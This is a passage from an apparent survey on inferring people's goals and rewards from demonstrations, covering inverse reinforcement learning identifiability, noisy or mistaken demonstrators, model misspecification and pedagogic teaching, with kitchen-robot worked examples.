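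|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann demonstrator takes each action in each state | Shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state the same |
| Recordings of a Boltzmann demonstrator | The same, plus changes to rewards for events that cannot occur from the starting states |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, plus changes to rewards for events that cannot occur from there |
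| Noisy choices between fragments of runs | Only changes to rewards for impossible events |

An imperfect demonstrator reveals more about the strength of a preference than a perfect one. With two options and β = 1, someone who takes the better option 88% of the time values it about 2 more than the other, and someone who takes it 99.3% of the time values it about 5 more. A perfect demonstrator would take it every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Estimating such percentages also takes many choices in the same situation, while a single demonstration usually contains only one.

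The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead the robot to the same plan. Most kinds of data are enough to ensure this in an unchanged environment, but they may not be enough in a new kitchen. Suppose that when a person slides a mug along a counter, it tips over half the time, and the learner finds that the average reward for sliding it is zero. This could mean that the person doesn't care whether the mug tips over, or that an upright mug is worth 10 and a tipped one −10. On a rougher counter where the mug always tips over, sliding it is worth 0 in the first case and −10 in the second.

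Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If only average rewards can be inferred from the data, then wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, its learned reward there could be anything. An engineer can avoid the problem by making the reward depend only on the starting state and the action, but then the reward at the moment a mug lands is the same whether it is upright or tipped.

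Lists of predicates avoid much of this ambiguity because they can't express most of these reward functions. The goal on_stove(bowl) means the same thing in every kitchen and can't include a hidden bonus for storing the box. However, predicate lists also can't express some preferences that people have.

### More kitchens and more patience

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann demonstrator who takes future rewards into account. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and let λ be 1/β. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour:

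R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

Counting the unknowns shows why v can be chosen freely. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 unknown rewards. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the learner observes only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state. The averages in the formula are for the old kitchen, so a choice of v that doesn't affect behaviour there can change what the robot does in a kitchen where actions have different effects.

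*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so it does not reveal anything that raises the value of all of them equally. The same limit applies to robots trained as diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise. According to *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), such a policy contains an exact ranking of the actions within each state but no way to compare one state with another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to continuous quantities, such as positions.

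Demonstrators who are still learning the task reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if a system assumes only that the demonstrator's average shortfall disappears with practice, it can infer their preferred action in each state but generally not how they rank the other actions. The system can infer more if it assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, with an accuracy that depends on how often the person visits each state.

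One way past the limit is an extra assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two standard ones, from econometrics and machine learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a newer result by van der Laan and colleagues, which says that it is enough to know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Say that policy is to stand still, which leaves the scene as it is. Cao and colleagues' formula then becomes

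0 = λ log π(wait | s) + v(s) − γv(s)

and so v(s) = −λ log π(wait | s) / (1 − γ). The learner can calculate every value, and from there every reward, from how often the person waits. But the answer is only as good as the assumption, and waiting is not worth zero to a cook whose soup is boiling over.

Another way to narrow down the reward is to collect different data. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same rewards are enough if their discount rates differ or their actions have sufficiently different effects. In the example with 100 states, comparing the two demonstrators gives 500 equations for 200 unknown state values. If their situations differ enough, solving these equations determines the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

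Demonstrations from people with different discount factors help a learner distinguish means from ends. Suppose clearing the counter gives a cook a reward r immediately and allows another reward w one step later, so its total value is r + γw, where γ is the cook's discount factor. A patient cook with γ = 0.9 acts as if clearing the counter were worth 10. That value fits both a cook who likes a clear counter (r = 10, w = 0) and one who mostly likes what comes next (r = 1, w = 10). If an impatient cook with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 acts as if it were worth 6, the difference of 4 must equal 0.4w. So w is 10 and r is 1, which means clearing the counter is mostly a means. The learner needs to know each cook's discount factor to calculate this.

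A robot may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned in sufficiently varied environments will work in new ones, even if it isn't fully identified. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) similarly tries to recover any reward machine that would lead to the same behaviour as the true one. A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards for completing the stages of a task, and in this paper the learner doesn't know in advance which events mark those stages.

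### If the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

All these ways of narrowing the choice assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer that too. Imagine three cooks who behave identically in every kitchen:

| Cook | What the cook wants | How the cook chooses actions | What a robot should do for the cook |
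|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | The bowl on the stove | Picks the best action for the goal | Put the bowl on the stove |
| Anti-rational | The bowl anywhere but on the stove | Picks the worst action for the goal | Keep the bowl off the stove |
| Habitual | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing in particular |

Under the Boltzmann model, the rational and anti-rational cooks are equally likely to produce any given demonstration. Reversing the sign of both β and the costs leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(−β × cost) = exp(−(−β) × (−cost)).

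Watching the cooks in more kitchens doesn't help tell them apart, because the habitual cook's rule can be to do whatever an efficient cook who wanted the bowl on the stove would do, in a kitchen of any layout. This problem is deeper than the one with the cracker box, where moving the box would separate the two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some way of choosing actions would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its shortfall from the best possible behaviour under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could have under any reward function.

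The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of what the person wants and how they choose. They argue as follows:

1. Any such description is enough to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
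2. The habitual explanation takes a description of the behaviour and adds only that the person wants nothing, so it is close to the minimum length. Two others are nearly as short: that the person wants only to behave this way and does so, or wants the opposite and always does the worst thing.
3. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes.

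The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of a person would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds about their own values depending on the order in which they are asked questions.

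However, a description can be very long and still be the shortest one available. If people's behaviour comes from a brain that pursues goals by planning, the shortest description of that behaviour may mention the goals and the planning, so the habitual explanation would be no simpler for leaving them out. The argument may also be too broad, since one could likewise replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that ever happens, and few scientists regard that as a reason to distrust simplicity. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use either version, whereas the robot still has to decide which of the three equally predictable cooks it is helping.

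The anti-rational cook is harder to dismiss, because reversing the true explanation makes it only slightly longer. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits would still make the rational cook 1,024 times as likely as the anti-rational one. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for choosing the worst option, the reversed explanation might be shorter, and we can't determine which language to use from the cook's behaviour.

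A better reply is to assume that people are more likely than chance to do what serves their goals. In the Boltzmann model, this means β is greater than zero, which rules out both the anti-rational and the habitual cook. The inverse-planning methods that robots use already make this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept such a solution, and suggest that people usually agree about what others want because they share such assumptions. They argue that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply them.

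When a robot watches someone put a bowl on a stove, telling the person's mistakes from their intended actions matters little in practice. It matters more where people often act against their own interests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that people even approximately maximise a utility function.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but one would have to trust that a variable called "cards" represents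 the cards. A cook's remark, such as "I'll just put these crackers away", is easier evidence to obtain, though the learner has to assume that the cook is honest and means storage by "away".

### Breaking ties

With a rational demonstrator and only one recording, several goals usually remain. If the robot has to act on one of them, it needs a rule for choosing, and the rules in use can disagree. Suppose a cook carries the cracker box across the room to storage, although a small push would have cleared the bowl's path:

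| Rule | Choice | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The most general intention in the library | Cook only | Treats two separate wishes as one |
| The goal for which the actions waste least effort | Store and cook | Finds a purpose in an absent-minded detour |
| The most specific goal that fits | Store and cook | Treats habits and coincidences as requirements |

CERIL prefers general intentions, Huang and colleagues compare wasted effort, and Rational Inverse Reasoning considers both effort and specificity.

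Ng and Russell instead proposed choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrated policy better than its rivals by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes inefficient, so a person's behaviour may not be clearly better than the alternatives under their actual reward. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to assign a probability to every reward function, rather than choosing one.

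Probabilities also explain why a more specific goal can be the better choice. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to carry out a general goal, and only five of them satisfy a more specific one. If a demonstration fits both, it has a probability of 1/100 under the general goal and 1/5 under the specific one, so it favours the specific goal by 20 to 1. Three independent demonstrations that fit both favour it by 8,000 (20³) to 1. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle.

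The general goal may still be more plausible to begin with. If it starts out 99 times as probable as the specific one, the probability of the specific goal rises like this:

| Demonstrations that fit both goals | Odds from the demonstrations | Probability of the specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 400 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 1 | 99% |

A single demonstration outside the five would rule out the specific goal, unless the learner allows for mistakes. If people with the specific goal make mistakes 5% of the time, and are then equally likely to do any of the other 95 things, each demonstration among the five favours the specific goal by 19 to 1. Each demonstration outside the five favours the general goal by the same ratio, so it cancels one demonstration among the five.

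These odds assume that the demonstrator was free to choose among all 100 ways. If the kitchen allowed only the five that satisfy both goals, the demonstration had a probability of 1/5 under either goal, so it favours neither. This happens when storage is the only place to put the cracker box. The odds also assume that each demonstration is an independent choice. Three recordings of someone repeating the same routine in the same kitchen may provide little more evidence than one.

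The same arithmetic can compare the 63 combinations of predicates. The starting goal is on_stove(bowl), and each additional predicate is assumed to halve a goal's prior probability. If there are ten equally likely places to move the box out of the bowl's way, and storage is one of them, then finding it in storage favours including that predicate by 10 to 1, or 5 to 1 after the prior. A clear path is necessary for cooking anyway, so it adds no evidence, and the prior favours leaving it out. If people who don't need the cupboard door shut still shut it 80% of the time, one demonstration favours including it by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 to 1, which is not enough to outweigh the prior. After four independent demonstrations, the odds are 1.25⁴ / 2, or about 1.2 to 1 in favour, and the learner would add a shut door to the goal of someone who closes cupboards only out of habit.

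## Demonstrations that are incomplete, mistaken or misread

Habits like shutting the cupboard door can mislead a learner even when the recording is accurate and the cook succeeds. But objects often go out of the camera's view, and cooks often forget steps, drop things and plan badly. A learner that doesn't allow for these problems can reject the right goal or infer a wrong one from an accident.

### Gaps and false readings

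A cook leaning over a counter can block an overhead camera's view of the bowl, and the software may mistake a mustard bottle for a sugar box. Either error can prevent CERIL from inferring the true intention, because its recipes allow no missing or extra steps. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method handles missing observations better, because a plan may include unobserved actions. But it doesn't count how many unobserved steps each goal requires, and it gives the true goal a probability of zero if no plan for that goal can include a false observation.

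Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, put a price on both faults. Their planner has to deal with every recorded change in order. It can explain a change for free if the plan has made it true by then, or discard it for a fixed cost. An action also costs more if it would have caused a visible change that isn't in the recording. The total for a plan is

V = cost of actions + 2 × (predicted changes that nobody recorded) + 4 × (recorded changes the plan can't explain)

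The weights 2 and 4 are the ones they used in their experiments, and other values made little difference. Suppose a recording shows only that the stove came on and that someone then grasped the bowl:

| Goal | Plan | Cost of actions | Unrecorded changes | Unexplained changes | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the soup | Turn on the stove, grasp the bowl, put it on the stove | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Wash the bowl | Grasp the bowl, put it in the sink | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

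Each plan's weight is 1 minus its share of the total V. Heating the soup gets 1 − 5/13, or 62%, and washing the bowl gets 38%. The observations didn't include the bowl reaching the stove, but the planner added that step.

With real problems, the planner generates many plans, and a goal's probability is the sum of the weights of the plans that reach it. Sohrabi and colleagues tried using the 1,000 cheapest plans and using 50 deliberately varied ones. They tested both on more than 1,000 problems in four domains. Some recordings left out up to three quarters of the observations, and some contained two false ones. The table shows how often the true goal either came first or had a probability above 5%:

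| Method | All problems | Problems with false observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner | 59% | 35% |
| 1,000 cheapest plans | 60% | 46% |
| 50 varied plans | 83% | 79% |

This is a generous measure. The version with varied plans ranked the true goal first in 42% to 58% of problems in a domain with only two candidate goals, which is about as good as guessing. Ramírez and Geffner's method ranked it first, sometimes in a tie, in at least 81%. The weighting formula may partly explain the poor result. In its basic form, if one of 50 plans has twice the V of the others, its weight is only 2% lower, so a goal's probability depends mostly on how many of the sampled plans reach it.

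Some demonstrations record only scenes, as in a series of photographs, or only actions, as in a log of commands. Wen and Amado (2025), in *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, reconstruct the missing half. Their system first practises reaching each candidate goal in simulation. To fill in an action between two scenes, it gives every possible action two scores, one for how useful the action was in the first scene during practice and one for how strongly it tended to lead to the second. It chooses the action with the highest product of the two scores. It fills in missing scenes in a similar way, from the actions on either side. The scores combine practice runs for all the goals, so the reconstruction doesn't favour any one of them.

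The system often got more than 60% of the missing items right, and 97% at best. That was usually enough to recognise the goal. When it had only actions, its scores stayed above 94% on every measure. When it had only scenes, they were above 95% in most domains and 85% for block stacking. Wen and Amado also added false observations to recordings that had both scenes and actions. These are the F1 scores:

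| Domain | Without noise | With noise | Best rival with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grid navigation | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Without noise, one competing method was slightly more accurate than the paper's method on the Tower of Hanoi (97% to 96%), although the paper's summary says that its method outperformed the others in every domain. Each setting had only ten problems with four candidate goals, so small differences mean little. The system is also slow, especially when it has to fill in missing actions or scenes, which limits its use in real time. It assumes that the observed actions belong to an optimal plan, so it can correct errors in the recording but not mistakes in the demonstrator's plan.

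### Goals behind failed plans

Meltzoff's toddlers could infer an adult's goal from attempts that never succeeded, but many of the methods described so far can't. If the person has made their goal impossible to reach, Ramírez and Geffner's method finds no plan for it and gives it a probability of zero. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* also rules out any goal that the demonstration doesn't satisfy.

Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, infer goals from mistaken demonstrations by modelling how the person plans. In their main example, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may use its only key on the first door instead of collecting two other keys first. It then gets stuck at the second door, but an observer can still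 tell which gem it wanted.

The model assumes that the agent looks only a few steps ahead. It considers a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit is random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The search is also imperfect. The agent usually considers promising states first, but not always:

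P(consider a state next) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost to the goal) / noise)

In the maze, the estimate is a distance that ignores doors, so moving towards a gem looks like progress even if the agent lacks a key it will need.

To infer the goal, the learner uses a particle filter, a method that tracks many hypotheses at once and updates them as evidence arrives:

1. Create a set of hypotheses, each with a goal drawn from the prior. The main experiments used ten for each candidate goal.
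2. Give each hypothesis a partial plan by running the limited search for its goal. Extend the plan only when it runs out or no longer fits the situation.
3. After each observation, raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lower the weight of the others.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy them and drop the weakest. The learner can also propose new goals near the agent's current position, or replan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.
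5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

Suppose there are ten hypotheses for each gem, and the agent unlocks the first door on the way to the red one. If seven red hypotheses, one blue and no yellow ones predicted this, the probability that the red gem is the goal is about 7/8, or 88%. This calculation does not depend on whether the agent can still get the red gem.

Tan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent knows the value of every state and chooses actions by the Boltzmann model. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per action:

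| Domain | Candidate goals | Limited search: correct | Full planning: correct | Limited search: seconds | Full planning: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The low scores for full planning mostly reflect a lack of computing time. In the gem and server domains, full planning did no better than chance because its estimates hadn't settled after 250,000 updates. A version given in advance the states that would come up scored 80% to 100%, better than limited search in all four domains, although nobody could use it on a live demonstration. So these results are good evidence that limited search is fast, but not that it models the demonstrators better.

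Separate evidence suggests that the limited-search model resembles human reasoning. Eight people judged ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-search model and 0.51 with the version of the full-planning model that was given the states in advance. In one case, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another. People quickly saw that it wanted the blue gem, but the full-planning model continued to rate the yellow one as more likely, because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random error.

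Most of the demonstrators were simulated, many of them with the same limited-search model that the learner used. But the researchers also recorded five people, who each completed 30 demonstrations. In the maze, the method identified people's goals 79% of the time, compared with 73% for simulated demonstrators that matched its assumptions. With the blocks, it identified 73% of people's goals, compared with 87% for those simulated demonstrators. Five people are too few to say much about people in general, but the method doesn't seem to depend on the demonstrator planning exactly as it assumes.

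### Slips and muddled goals

A person can also plan well and then do the wrong thing. Someone who takes one step out of the house and goes back for their keys probably slipped up, while someone who walks to the bus stop first probably planned badly. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, which extends the limited-search model to cover both kinds of mistake. In their model, the agent has a small chance at each step of doing something other than what it planned. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer".

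In the maze, 18 people watched 16 paths and chose the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. In one path, the agent used its key too early and could no longer reach the red gem. As soon as it opened the first door, people inferred that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. The extended model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach.

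Across all 16 paths, the extended model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87, the highest of the models tested. On paths that contained only slips, though, it did slightly worse than models that allow for slips but not for bad planning. In the word game, 27 people watched the agent misspell "pear". They identified the word once all four letters were in the stack, and were still confident when the agent took the stack apart to correct it. A learner that treated every finished stack as a goal would have concluded that the goal was to spell "paer".

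These experiments test whether a model's judgments of mistakes match people's. The researchers designed the mistakes, so the results don't show how often real demonstrators make each kind. Each allowance for mistakes also reduces how much a learner can infer from every action, because any action could be explained as a slip.

### A detour by mistake

The rationality parameter, β, sets this price in the simplest models. Suppose a cook carrying a bowl to the stove walks to the fridge first, out of habit, which adds 3 to the cost of the trip. The cook may want only to reach the stove, or may want to stop at the fridge on the way. Say that stopping at the fridge has a prior of 10%, and that the only routes are the direct one and the one past the fridge. A cook who wants the stop always takes the detour. One who doesn't takes it with a probability of

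P(detour | stove only) = 1 / (1 + exp(3β))

This gives the following results after one demonstration:

| β | Probability of the detour if the cook wants only the stove | Probability that the fridge is a subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 98% |

At β = 0.2, the learner treats the detour as noise, and the robot goes straight to the stove. If β is raised to 2, the learner infers with near certainty that the fridge matters, so the robot copies the mistake.

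A low β doesn't stop the learner from mistaking a habit for a subgoal. If the cook makes the same detour in three demonstrations, the probability of the subgoal at β = 0.5 is 38% after the first, 77% after the second and 95% after the third, because the learner treats each repetition as an independent choice. A low β also makes the learner likely to miss a real subgoal. It can work better to allow for slips explicitly. If the learner keeps β at 2 but assumes that 5% of cooks who want only the stove walk to the fridge by accident, the probability of the subgoal after one demonstration falls from 98% to 68%. The learner still favours the wrong goal, but one demonstration without the detour would be enough to change its conclusion.

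### When a small error in the model matters

A wrong β can be harmless when the learner has unlimited data and infers the rewards itself. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a learner gets only the scale of the rewards wrong, so it still ranks every policy in the right order. This result doesn't apply to the trip to the fridge, where the costs are fixed in advance and the learner sees only one trip.

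If the learned reward only has to identify the best actions correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates many other errors too. The person can deviate from the model in any way, as long as they take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. A cook who nearly always makes a pointless trip to the fridge breaks this condition. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors.

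None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of what actions do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slight error of this kind can make a large difference to the learned reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected only a slight difference in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

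A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead a learner to infer the wrong rewards when large rewards nearly cancel out. Suppose a chore brings a reward of −90 now and 101 one step later. Its total value is −90 + 0.90 × 101 = 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.90, but about −0.1 with a factor of 0.89, so it is worth doing only in the first case. If the person's factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.90, the learner may see them do the chore and infer these rewards, which would have led them to refuse it.

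Errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. Under the Boltzmann model, two people with opposite preferences behave almost identically if both are nearly indifferent between all actions. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the action probabilities can therefore lead a learner to infer a reward function at a distance close to 1 from the true one. A learner estimates those probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations, so its estimates will always contain some error.

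Simple goals avoid part of the problem. If only one event earns a reward, such as the bowl reaching the stove, the discount factor doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Skalse and Abate note this exception in their first paper. The exception doesn't apply if the reward also includes a penalty for each step.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as the exact place where someone puts down a bowl, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model as little as one likes but has very different rewards. But constructing this demonstrator requires changing the model at exactly the recorded actions, and such a change is unlikely to happen by chance.

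Under a further condition, they prove that the damage stays in proportion to the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found that the condition holds for many natural biases, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

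Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, they bound the error in the model by

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the discount factor / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to about 9. By comparison, the divergence is only 1.6 when a person always takes the same action and the model guesses at random among five. The actual error may be far below the bound, but the bound alone doesn't show that.

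Their experiments are more reassuring. In simulated mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game, in which the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot to this policy. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

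Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, since two sets of tiny rewards can be close and still rank everything in opposite orders. Both objections are fair, but neither undermines the landing experiment, where the pad's position was the only unknown. That experiment is good evidence for problems with one or two unknowns. A reward function with many features has many more ways to include large rewards that nearly cancel out.

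A learner infers a person's goals better if it models the kind of mistakes that person makes. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared learners that modeled the bias correctly with ones that assumed the Boltzmann model. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did much more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a better one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

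### Recent tests

A system can learn a model of people's mistakes from examples, so its designers don't have to choose one. *GRAIL* (2026) uses imitation learning to train a policy for each candidate goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches the new behaviour. If people who want the stove usually go past the fridge, the policy for the stove will include the detour, and the learner won't mistake it for a subgoal. In a simulated grid with inefficient demonstrators, six goals and only a tenth of each path visible, three versions of the method scored between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.31 for an earlier method. The earlier methods did better only with perfect demonstrations or very few goals. The approach needs demonstrations for every candidate goal in advance, which a robot watching an unfamiliar task doesn't have.

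Much of the recent evidence still comes from simulated demonstrators, including the results for *GRAIL* and for Wen and Amado's method. The robot tests of *Rational Inverse Reasoning* did use human demonstrators, but the method can't learn from failed attempts. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists as limitations its assumptions that people always act rationally, make no mistakes and don't change the task partway through. The maze test with five people and the landing game test with ten are more directly relevant to flawed human behaviour, but they are small, and neither involved a physical task like cooking.

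## Reducing doubt through teaching, questions and cautious plans

A learner with several candidate goals doesn't have to commit to the most probable one. The demonstrator may choose actions that make the goal clear and may say something about it. If doubt remains, the learner can ask a question or pick a plan that works for more than one goal.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

Most goal-inference methods assume that people act as they would if nobody were watching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this behavior with that of someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken, who deliberately washes their hands where the beginner can see.

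Their model starts with a person who is simply doing the task and follows the Boltzmann model. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from this person's demonstration, d. A person who is showing the task instead prefers demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right goal:

P_show(d | goal) = P_observe(goal | d)^α / Σ P_observe(goal | d′)^α

The sum covers every demonstration d′ the person could give. At α = 0 the person picks one at random, and at very high α they always pick the clearest.

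In the earlier kitchen example, storing the cracker box takes the same effort as pushing it aside, so a cook with the cook-only goal stores it half the time, while one with the store-and-cook goal always does. With equal priors, a push makes the cook-only goal certain, and a trip to storage gives it a probability of 1/3. A cook-only teacher with α = 1 therefore pushes the box with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. If the learner expects this teaching, a trip to storage raises the probability that the cook wants the box stored to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, compared with 67% otherwise.

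Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner would do after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. People who were showing a partner took the clearer routes 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

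In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points per step. People in the showing group went out of their way to step on safe colours, and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the showing group, even though it did not account for teaching. But detours over safe tiles carried no penalty in this game. In a kitchen, where every step takes effort, a learner that assumes efficiency could mistake such a detour for a subgoal.

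A learner that expects teaching will be overconfident if the person isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, the four possible combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't expect it.
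4. The person doesn't teach and the robot expects it.

The proof has two steps. A robot does at least as well with a correct assumption as with a wrong one, so the first combination ranks no lower than the second, and the third no lower than the fourth. By definition, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well with it as without it, so the second ranks no lower than the third.

Milli and Dragan then tried both kinds of robot on the data from the coloured tiles. The robot that didn't expect teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the teaching model fitted better than the ordinary model for only 70% of those people. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly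 changed. That fall is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. Using a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help, because predicting actions from a goal is a different task from inferring the goal from actions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a robot that doesn't expect teaching can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes. The first two blocks form a stack. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

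Suppose the robot assigns A a probability of 20%, and the person goes next. Someone who wants A always puts a block at the side, but someone who wants B does so half the time, so a block at the side raises the probability of A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also completes B, so the person can't get A either way.

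A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wants B would put a block on top, because that leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A. If one person in five wants A, the robot completes the right shape this often:

| | Robot doesn't expect teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses a clear signal | 80% | 100% |
| Person doesn't think about signals | 80% | 60% |

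The figure is 60% because half the people who want B start at the side without meaning anything by it. With these numbers, expecting people to teach improves the results if more than half of them choose clear signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that people lose nothing by signalling clearly in games like this one, but did not test how many would do so.

### Using actions to understand an instruction

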